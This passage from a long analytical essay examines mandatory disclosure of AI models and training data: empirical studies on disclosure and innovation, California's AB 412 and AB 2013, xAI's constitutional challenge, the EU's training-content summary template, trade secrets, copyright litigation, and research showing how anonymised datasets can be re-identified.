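The patent studies are weaker evidence for publishing models, because a patent holder can stop rivals from using what they read. Under the 1999 law, inventors who received a patent could also claim royalties for use of the invention between publication and grant, and those who did not seek foreign patents could opt out of early publication. A bank that had to publish its weights would get no exclusive right in return, and a rival could run the model the same day. The studies therefore provide considerable evidence about the benefits of disclosure but little about what happens when rivals can also take the product.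 They also concern written descriptions of inventions, and a description of how the bank trained its model might bring much of the same benefit without giving away the weights.

### Evidence from company accounts

Company accounts are a better comparison for machine learning than patents in one respect, because firms that publish them get no exclusive rights in return. The European Union requires limited-liability companies to publish financial statements and a report on their risks, research and strategy, though each country can exempt smaller private companies from most of these requirements. The accounts can show a competitor that a small firm has found a profitable market, but they do not explain how its product works.

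*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) compared industries in up to 26 European countries between 2000 and 2018. An asset threshold for mandatory reporting covers more firms in industries that need expensive machinery, and countries set their thresholds at different levels. The researchers applied each country's thresholds to the same set of firm sizes for each industry, so that differences in firm size between countries would not distort the comparison. Firms had reported their innovations confidentially in an official survey, so they had no reason to conceal those innovations from competitors.

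Where the disclosure rules covered an additional 10% of an industry's firms, the share of firms that innovated was 5% lower. For example, if 40 in every 100 firms would otherwise have innovated, 38 did. Average spending on innovation per firm also fell, but the industry's total spending did not, because a few firms, mostly larger ones, spent more.

Germany provided a second test because it did not enforce its reporting rules until 2007. After enforcement began, innovation fell in local markets with many limited-liability companies, compared with markets where more firms were not covered by the rules. In Germany, total spending fell as well. The decline came largely from niche markets with one or two firms, most of them small. Their accounts could reveal a profitable niche, but they had few neighbours who could learn anything useful from those accounts.

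Breuer and colleagues warn that the shift towards larger firms may reflect the particular rules they studied. The largest European firms always have to report, so the study could only compare differences in the rules for smaller firms. A rule that applied only to the biggest AI developers might instead shift innovation towards smaller ones.

Publishing a model would reveal far more than publishing accounts. If revealing that a market is profitable discourages some small firms, publishing the product itself should discourage more of them. But other firms can also build more on a model than on an income statement, so the gains could be larger too. The study gives good reason to expect losses among small firms, but we cannot use it to predict the total effect of opening up models.

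### What AI developers say and do

Direct evidence from AI companies is mostly their statements and choices. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of how it had assembled the training data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a Californian bill by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, includes this statement in a longer quotation about secrecy. According to Hattingh's *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged a Californian law that requires only high-level information about training data.

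Companies may also have reasons for secrecy other than competition. The same analysis quotes a finding that many do not document their training data even internally, for fear of discovering personal information or copyrighted material in it. Such a company would oppose disclosure even if its rivals could learn nothing from it.

The Chinese developers of open-weight models show that at least some businesses can publish their models and still invest seriously in new ones. But these developers can keep their next model private, which a mandate would not allow.

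Distillation provides another rough test. If Anthropic's account of the campaigns against it is right, copying on that scale did not stop the company from releasing new models, though it may have made it less willing to spend money on them. A better test would be closer to the twin patents, comparing similar developers when only some had to publish.

### The cost of complying

A disclosure rule can also stop a project even if rivals learn nothing from it, because collecting the information, checking it and handling requests all take work. For the bank, this work adds to the €100,000 cost but leaves the lead unchanged. If the work costs €15,000, the project needs a lead of 11.5 months instead of ten. With the same compliance cost, a project ten times as large, which costs €1 million and earns €100,000 a month, would need only 10.15 months. Fixed compliance costs therefore hurt small projects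 most.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, has used a similar argument against California's A.B. 412, a bill about copyrighted works in the training data of generative AI. The state Assembly passed the bill 45 to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. It then stalled until the following year, as Mullin (2025) reported for the EFF in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*.

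The version of May 28, 2026 would have required developers to record every registered work they knew they had used, make reasonable efforts to identify any others, along with the owners, and answer copyright owners' requests within 30 days. In a letter to the committee, EFF (2026) called this impossible. The US Copyright Office offers no automated, large-scale search of its records, and a single registration may cover a group of photographs with little information about each. A website can contain millions of posts and pictures with no reliable sign of which are registered. EFF argued that the burden would entrench larger companies, which could at least afford to try.

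Chudi Iregbulem, the founder of a three-person start-up whose app recommends music and concerts, made the same complaint at a hearing on June 8, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said his company would have to document every song its users had ever listened to, publish the list and notify every owner. This overstated the bill, which required companies to answer only owners who asked. The bill may not have applied to his app at all, since the app does not generate music. But a small company might have to pay a lawyer to find that out, a cost Iregbulem also mentioned.

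Supporters replied that the search was feasible. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told the hearing that Dell, NetApp and HP already sell well-known technology for finding duplicate or very similar files. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, answered that a method loose enough to recognise altered copies will also produce false matches, and that no single method works for text, pictures, sound and video. Zhao was describing how to find a known work in a large collection, which does not resolve EFF's objection that developers cannot tell which of millions of items have registered owners.

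The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, accepted amendments that largely removed this problem. The California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), as amended on June 30, no longer requires developers to keep a list of all the works they used. Instead, a copyright owner must send a request with proof of identity and the works' registration numbers, and the developer has 30 days to search its data and reply. Each reply covers only one owner's works, so a competitor would learn little from it.

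Complying with the amended bill is still difficult in some cases. Masnick and Mullin (2026) point out in *ab 412* that owners can register some works, such as proprietary software, without depositing a publicly viewable sample. The bill does not require owners to send developers a copy in a form suitable for training, so a developer might have to search for a work it cannot easily inspect. Each day's delay also counts as a separate violation, with a penalty of at least $1,000, so a developer that answered 100 owners 30 days late could owe $3 million. However, owners would have to give notice before suing, and the developer could avoid the penalty by supplying the information within 30 days.

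Small creators face high costs when developers don't have to disclose which individual works they used. California already requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, but according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an artist who wants to know whether a developer used a particular drawing has to sue, which many cannot afford. The amended bill would have let artists request this information instead, at the developer's expense.

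EFF's argument about large companies is weaker against this version, but it still partly applies. The bill has no exemption for small firms, so a start-up and a large company would both need a search tool that recognises cropped, resized or excerpted works. The large company would probably receive more requests and have higher total costs, but it could spread the cost of the tool over far more revenue. A size threshold could spare the start-up, but artists would then have to sue to find out whether it had used their work.

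A.B. 412 exempted models trained only on datasets that anyone can obtain for free. A small developer could therefore have avoided the cost of answering requests by publishing its data, but its competitors could then have used the data too. The bill never became law in this form because the committee considering it held it back on August 13.

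## Trade secrets and the laws on disclosing training data

A developer that discloses information about its training data can lose a legal right as well as its lead over rivals. Much of this information may qualify as a trade secret, and that protection ends when the information becomes public. xAI makes this argument in its case against California's training data law, which requires only a summary. European law also requires a summary, but it is meant to settle in advance how much a developer can withhold.

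### What publication does to a trade secret

Under both Californian and federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner has tried to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. The four weights in the bank's scoring rule could qualify, since a competitor would gain from having them and the bank could keep them in a file that only a few employees can open. If the bank left the file where any visitor could read it, it would probably lose its claim, even though the weights would be just as useful to a competitor.

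A trade secret can consist entirely of public information. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the example of legal data. Many developers would collect rulings from the courts' websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a legal website that anyone can visit. If Justia's data improved a model, competitors would like to know. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources and size of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them.

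The owner of a trade secret can share it without losing legal protection if the recipient promises confidentiality, so a bank could show its model's weights to an auditor on those terms. Publication ends the protection, and a trade secret, unlike a patent, gives its owner no rights over public information.

In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the US Supreme Court considered a federal law that let regulators disclose some of the test data Monsanto had given them on its pesticides. The court held that trade secrets are property, so forced disclosure can be a taking, for which the Constitution requires compensation. Monsanto could have a claim for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, because the law then guaranteed confidentiality, but not for data it submitted later, when it knew the government might disclose them. A law requiring disclosure of training data is therefore safer from takings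 claims if it applies only to future models.

### A secret score in a criminal court

Trade secrecy can also keep information from someone who needs it to defend himself. In State v. Loomis (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered his score from COMPAS. This commercial program estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how the program weighed his answers.

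The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It also required future reports to carry a warning to judges about the program's limitations, including the secrecy of its method. The warning may make judges more cautious, but it doesn't help a defendant find a mistake. If COMPAS gave far too much weight to one answer, Loomis could confirm that the answer was correct and never discover the problem.

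### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires disclosure about the data used to train generative AI, which produces text, pictures and other content. It would not have helped Loomis, because it does not cover other kinds of AI or require disclosure of a model's weights. An earlier version covered AI in general, and the California Bankers Association was among its opponents, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). The final law does not cover a bank's scoring model, although it would cover a chatbot that the bank built for the public.

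Since January 1, 2026, developers have had to post documentation about their training data for every covered system released since the start of 2022. They must update it whenever they release a new system or substantially modify an old one. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve topics. Two concern where the data came from: their sources or owners, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Five concern the contents:

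- the number of data points
- the types of data points
- whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of customers

Three more topics are how the data serve the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or changed them, and whether it used synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real data. The last two are when the data were collected and when they were first used. The law defines training to include testing and validation, so a developer apparently has to describe its test sets too, though it does not have to publish them.

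California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish only a "high-level summary" of their datasets, and it does not define that phrase. A stricter earlier version, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), required a description of each dataset, including sample values. The final law allows ranges for the number of data points and estimates for datasets that keep changing. In an article, the law firm ECJ asks whether a developer could list its sources without connecting them to particular datasets. If the developer had bought several datasets through one broker, the public might then learn little more than the broker's name. ECJ says a single summary of all the datasets arguably conflicts with the law's text and purpose.

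AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or the operation of aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal entity. It has no exemption for trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that another Californian law, SB 53, lets AI developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Allowing redaction under AB 2013 would protect xAI's sources but would also let developers decide, at least at first, what to withhold from the public.

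The law contains no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj expects the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. The state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that, in its view, revealed no trade secrets. It feared that the state would demand more, and on January 16 it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

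xAI's property claim follows Monsanto. It argued that its dataset information is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that publication would destroy this value without compensation. It started developing models in early 2023, before the bill existed, and said it had expected the law to go on protecting its secrets. This argument fits Monsanto's distinction well for xAI's older models. It fits less well for any model that xAI started after September 2024, when it knew about the disclosure rule.

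xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's choice of what not to say as well as what to say. It claimed that only competitors would benefit, because consumers judge a model by how well it performs and lack the expertise to judge its datasets. Finally, it called the law too vague to follow, since a developer cannot know whether a high-level summary should be 100 words long or 100 pages.

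Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted xAI had standing to sue, because it faced a credible risk of enforcement, but found that it had described its industry rather than its own secrets. xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

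A company can describe its secret precisely without revealing it in a public complaint, because courts can receive such evidence under seal. xAI itself cited a court order that protected OpenAI's training data during a copyright case. The judge did not rule out that datasets could be trade secrets, so xAI may do better with specific evidence.

The vagueness claim also failed at this stage. The judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint with apparent ease. The speech claim came closest to succeeding. The judge found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on it, but an injunction requires that success be likely.

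### How closely a court should examine the law

The speech claim depends largely on which test the court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling reason for the law and a close fit between the law and that reason. Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they give customers information about a product. Under that test, the law must directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary. A more lenient test, from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), applies to factual, uncontroversial statements that companies must make about their products. Under Zauderer, the requirement mainly has to be reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

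xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its opening brief in May called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argued that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had put forward, and that it was not enough to justify the law. In its reply in September, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

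California answered in a July brief that the summaries help people choose between models and are therefore "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). It also argued that xAI had not identified any trade secret that the law would require it to publish.

Several groups filed briefs on California's side. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares the summary to the ingredient label on food. It argues that artists want to know whether developers paid for their data, and that companies buying AI want to know whether a model might expose them to legal claims. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also favours a relaxed test for laws that help accurate information about products reach the public, even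 though the institute exists to defend free speech, the right on which xAI relies.

The comparison with ingredients is a good answer to the claim that consumers cannot use the information. Few shoppers can assess a food additive, but they can avoid one after an expert has warned them about it. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a similar case, in which researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset widely used to train image generators. A parent who saw LAION-5B named in a summary could look up that finding. The comparison works less well for trade secrets, because a food label lists the ingredients without giving the recipe, whereas xAI says that its choice of training data is much of the recipe.

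Neither side can have everything it wants on the level of detail. If a few general sentences satisfy the law, as California's defence suggests, compliance does xAI little harm, but consumers can hardly use the summaries to compare models. If the law requires enough detail to help competitors, that detail would also help researchers and journalists, and xAI's claim that the public gains nothing is hard to believe.

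The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so a ruling for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

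Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI on speech could threaten AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, while a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws. Two supporters of the challenged law told Transformer that they expected California to win. The court can also treat parts of a disclosure law differently. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

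### The European summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This duty is about as vague as California's, but the Act also requires the European Commission to write a template. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, so that copyright owners and others can exercise their rights while developers keep their trade secrets. The Commission published the template in July 2025 and tried to serve both aims by requiring more detail about some kinds of data than others.

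| Information | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Websites from which the developer took data | Sources, with the level of detail left open | The top 10% of domains by amount of content; for small firms, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer |
| Data licensed from copyright owners | Sources or owners, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Whether the developer has such licences and for what kinds of content, but not the owners' names |
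| Other private datasets from third parties | The same as for licensed data | Names of datasets whose use is publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Amount of data | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | Broad bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text |

The template therefore hides a developer's private deals, which competitors might try to match, and reveals more about the public websites it used. A large developer that took data from a million domains would have to list 100,000 of them, while a small firm with the same data would list 1,000. A newspaper would probably be on the longer list, but an illustrator's small website might not be on either.

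This division would only partly satisfy xAI. The template would let it withhold the names of publishers that had sold it licences, but if it had taken a lot of text from Justia, Justia would appear on the list. Competitors would not learn how much Justia's text had improved the model, or how xAI had combined it with other data. They would still have to do some of the research themselves, so xAI would lose less than it has implied in its arguments about California.

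The EU AI Act's duty to publish a summary of training data took effect on August 2, 2025 for new models, while developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty also covers free and open-source models, although the Act exempts most of them from some other documentation duties.

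### When an applicant needs the secret

A summary of training data would do little to tell the applicant with 48 points why the bank refused her. European data protection law gives her a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), the mobile phone case on which BEUC relies, the company that had assessed the customer's credit argued that trade secrecy limited what it had to tell her.

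The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company had to explain, in a form she could understand, which of her personal data it had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. Like the bank's counterfactual explanation, this usually reveals little about the model.

Some conflict with trade secrecy may remain. If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Under the ruling, a country also cannot settle the matter in advance with a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access, as an Austrian law had done.

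Loomis would have been better off under this procedure. A Wisconsin judge could have examined the COMPAS weights in confidence and told him if one of them had distorted his score. But the procedure is slow and handles one dispute at a time. The customer had asked why she was refused a phone contract worth about €10 a month, and the EU's highest court had to decide how her request should be considered. Few people would pursue a dispute that far, and a company that expects them to give up has an incentive to call its information a trade secret.

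### What developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all posted summaries under California's law. OpenAI's covers its systems together and groups the data into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's is similarly broad. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found Anthropic's summary the most detailed of those from the three larger companies, but concluded that none of them was specific enough to guarantee the protection of personal data and copyright, though hardly any summary could. Its more serious criticism is that the summaries give people too little information to change how developers use data. An illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on her drawings might find a type of source and a range of dates, but not a list of works.

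OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries also weaken xAI's property claim. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts them, xAI will have to show why disclosing the same level of detail would harm it more than it harmed those companies.

Fewer companies had complied in Europe by early 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found only a handful of published summaries in March, and none from the major developers. Three came from small organisations that emphasise data transparency. The study rated the summaries' quality and concluded that a good summary is feasible. That conclusion is weaker evidence about companies like xAI, because an organisation that wants to be open about its data has probably chosen data it is happy to name. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, so the lack of summaries from major developers does not show how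 they respond to enforcement.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a Stanford-led team in December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. Training data was one of the areas about which the companies disclosed least. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall does not measure exactly how much less the companies disclosed. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14.

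Meta scored 31 and DeepSeek 32, although both had published the weights of their main models. A company can therefore give its model away and still keep its data secret. Competition might explain some of this secrecy, since the data would help rivals build the next version, but it may not be the main reason. It is odd for a company to give away its most expensive product and withhold even a general description of the data used to make it.

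### Copyright as a reason for silence

Developers who disclose their training data may attract lawsuits from its owners. When Meta described its first LLaMA model in February 2023, it listed a dataset called Books3, which contained pirated copies of nearly 200,000 books. In July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, citing this disclosure in their complaint. Later that month, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuit may not have caused this change.

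In the United States, the owner of a registered work can claim damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer that infringed the copyright in 100,000 books would owe at least $75 million, and could owe up to $15 billion if the infringement was wilful. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries.

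Not every such lawsuit succeeds. In 2025 a judge ruled for Meta on the claim that training on the authors' books infringed their copyright, though largely because the authors had made the wrong arguments. In Anthropic's case, another judge found that training on books was lawful but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. A developer that expects to win may still choose not to disclose its data, to avoid two years of litigation. Fear of lawsuits also explains better than fear of competitors why many companies are reluctant to document their data even internally.

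A developer worried about competitors would hide an unusual source that improved its model, but would lose little by naming one that everybody uses. A developer worried about copyright would hide a pirate library even if all its rivals had copied the same one. Secrecy about well-known sources is therefore some evidence that a developer is worried about copyright, but not proof, because the developer may also want to hide from competitors how much it relied on each source.

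AB 412 would have let copyright owners request the information that such a developer would want to hide. AB 2013 requires less. A developer can meet one of the law's requirements by confirming that its datasets include copyrighted material, which is true of almost any large collection of text from the internet. The name of a dataset is more useful to a copyright owner, who may be able to search the dataset for her work and find enough evidence to sue.

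A lawsuit over disclosed training data costs a developer money, just as losing a customer does. Whether society also loses depends on whether the developer broke the law. If it did, disclosure moves money from the developer to the people whose work it used, and secrecy had mainly protected it from paying them. If it did not, both sides spend money on lawyers, and the developer may give up lawful uses of data to avoid another claim. The economic defence of trade secrets supports keeping a clever choice of sources secret, but not hiding an infringement.

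## How published datasets expose the people in them

Trade-secret and copyright law protect the companies and authors who own training data, but usually not the people the data describe. A borrower does not own the bank's record of her loan, yet she suffers if a neighbour reads that she defaulted. The bank would delete the names before publishing its 10,000 loans, but suppose it keeps each borrower's sex, date of birth and postcode because outsiders would want them when looking for bias.

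### Why removing names is not enough

Two sexes, 365 birthdays and an 80-year range of ages give 2 × 365 × 80 = 58,400 combinations. A postcode with 8,000 residents has about seven combinations for every person, so most residents have one to themselves. If all combinations are equally likely, any one neighbour differs from the borrower with probability 1 − 1/58,400, and all 7,999 neighbours differ from her with probability

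(1 − 1/58,400)^7,999 ≈ 0.87

When the bank gives full dates of birth, about 87% of residents are unique in a postcode of about 8,000 people, and 65% are in a postcode of 25,000. If the bank gives only the year of birth, there are just 160 combinations. About 50 residents of the smaller postcode share each one, so almost nobody is unique.

The best-known estimate for a real population is in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000). Sweeney calculated from the 1990 census that sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code (the American postcode) probably singled out 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%. Her method tends to give a high figure. She divided each ZIP code's residents into age groups and counted everyone in a group as unique if it had no more people than there were possible combinations of sex and date of birth. For ages 19 to 24 there are 2 × 365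 × 6 = 4,380 combinations, so a ZIP code with 4,380 people of that age would add all 4,380 to her total. If their birthdays fell at random, only about 37% of them would be unique.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, assumed random birthdays and estimated that gender, ZIP code and full date of birth uniquely identified 61% of the population in 1990 and 63% in 2000. He could not fully explain the gap between his 1990 figure and Sweeney's, though he suspected that the 1990 census gave ages by ZIP code too coarsely. Sweeney's counting rule probably accounts for part of the gap. Golle's figures for 2000 show that uniqueness depends heavily on the exact day of birth.

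| Published with sex | Unique within ZIP code | Unique within county |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

The bank could therefore protect most borrowers from being singled out this way by dropping the day and month of birth. But a borrower can still be exposed when others share her details. If the file contains three women of her age and postcode and all three defaulted, the neighbour can tell that she defaulted without knowing which record is hers.

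### Putting a name to a record

A unique record still has no name on it. To find one, somebody has to match it with a second dataset that has names, which researchers call linkage. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave each voter's name and address along with sex, date of birth and ZIP code, and many American states were then collecting hospital records with the same three details and passing them on to researchers and companies. Anyone with both files could match a name to a diagnosis. Sweeney's most famous match was William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, whose medical information she identified in this way, according to Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*

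Sweeney's team later tried the method on the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers put health and genetic information online. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), about 579 of the 1,130 volunteers the team reviewed had given all three details. The team named 241 of these, or 42%, and the project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct. The 42% is well below Golle's 63%, presumably in part because some unique people do not appear on voter lists or in other public records. Uniqueness better indicates how many people an attacker could name with a complete list than how many a particular attacker will name.

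The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argues that such cases should not discredit the removal of identifying details in general. Golle's table supports this for records with only a few columns, where the publisher can see which ones could identify people and make them less precise. This is much harder when a record has hundreds of entries, any of which might help identify someone.

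### The Netflix ratings

In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. The records contained only films, ratings and dates, with no names, birth dates or postcodes. Netflix told subscribers that they probably could not reliably find even their own records.

A rough calculation suggests that knowing a few films a person has rated can be enough to identify them among 480,000 subscribers. Suppose that one subscriber in 100 has rated a certain film. Knowing that a colleague rated it cuts the candidates to 4,800. A second such film cuts them to 48, and a third leaves, on average, about 0.5 people besides the colleague. In practice, each film narrows the search less than this, because people who like one obscure horror film have often seen others, but knowing the dates and scores of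 the ratings narrows it further.

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) presents a program that scores every record by how well it fits what an attacker knows, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It reports a match only if the best record scores well ahead of the second best. Given eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days, the program could single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Without dates, six correct ratings out of eight were enough to single out 84% of subscribers, provided the films were outside the 500 most popular.

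Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so a record that matched well might have belonged to someone else. To test this, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the right record and ran the program again, and it usually reported no match. Netflix had also said that it altered some of the data, so the researchers found two acquaintances in the dataset and compared their records with their real rating histories. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one and 5 of 229 for the other, far too few to keep the program from finding the right record.

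These percentages assume that the attacker already has the ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov also looked for ratings on IMDb, where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. Because the site restricted automated collection, they used only a few dozen profiles and matched two to Netflix records. Both matches were very strong, but the researchers called this a proof of concept that could not show how many IMDb users were identifiable. From one man's Netflix record, they learned what he thought of films about politics, religion and homosexuality, which his IMDb page had not revealed. The beliefs they guessed from his ratings may have been wrong, but an employer who made the same guesses could still have held them against him.

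Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that releasing subscribers' ratings is a problem if it harms any of them, even though many would not mind strangers seeing theirs. They add that the harm can last. Once a subscriber has been identified, someone could use the old record to recognize her if she later discusses the same films under a false name.

De Laat argues that hotel and restaurant reviews ought to be public, since ranking sites exist to publish them. The same argument would cover the IMDb ratings but not the ratings people gave Netflix in private. The bank's simple loan file reveals less than either, but if the bank trained a model on card payments, publishing the payment data would expose people more than the Netflix ratings did. Anyone who had eaten with a borrower at two restaurants might be able to find everything else she had bought with her card.

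### Linkage from ordinary writing

Linking anonymous records to named people used to require either structured data or hours of manual investigation. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models with web search to do the investigation. They tested the method on several datasets, including partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic had published. From these, they chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The system proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine to be correct, though they could not be certain. A description of an unusual project can be enough to find the resulting paper and its authors.

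Lermen and colleagues identified a higher share, 67%, of 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News after removing direct identifiers from their profiles. But these users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they had probably been less careful than people who want to hide. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers think a skilled investigator could find whatever the models find, but the lower price means a publisher can no longer assume that nobody will try.

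### Passports and résumés in a web collection

Developers of image generators need so many examples that they collect pictures and captions from the web. DataComp CommonPool, which researchers released in 2023, lists 12.8 billion pairs of pictures and captions. It is a table of the captions and the pictures' web addresses, and it comes with a program that downloads the pictures. By 2025 people had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including CommonPool and its smaller subsets, more than two million times.

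Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined a random subset of 12.8 million pairs, or 0.1% of the collection. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates, some of them children's. A keyword search turned up 805 job applications that looked genuine. For 168 of these, they found a public profile or news item with the same name and at least three other matching facts. Allowing for sampling error, they would expect to find such a match for between 136,000 and 200,000 applications in the full collection. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some résumés and not every applicant has a public profile. Some résumés gave the birth dates of the applicant's children or the telephone numbers of referees, who may not have known that the document was online.

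CommonPool's creators tried to protect people by automatically blurring faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 pictures and checked by hand those in which only the second one had found a face. They found 854 pictures with real human faces that the first detector had missed entirely. That is few compared with the roughly 25,000 pictures in which the first detector had marked faces, but the same rate across the whole collection means at least 100 million pictures. Most of the missed faces were tiny and would be hard to recognise. But anyone who downloads the collection can switch the blurring off, and blurring a face doesn't hide much if the caption gives the person's name.

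A later audit suggests that automated searches for sensitive text would not solve the problem either. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports on 400,000 scanned pages that researchers have used since 2015 to test document-sorting programs. Most of the pages come from the files of American tobacco companies. Human readers found sensitive personal details on 15,956 of them, including 2,342 social security numbers. Of four commercial and open-source detectors, the best found 97% of the documents with social security numbers and the worst found 70%. The readers recorded eleven kinds of detail, and none of the detectors could look for seven of them, such as place of birth.

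Larson and Leach replaced most of the details with invented ones of the same type, in matching typefaces, and blanked out the rest. When they ran a document classifier on 445 altered résumés, it put every one in the same category as before, so the real numbers made no difference to this task. But people had to read 400,000 pages to make the changes, and CommonPool has 32,000 times as many pictures.

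### Whether the data were public already

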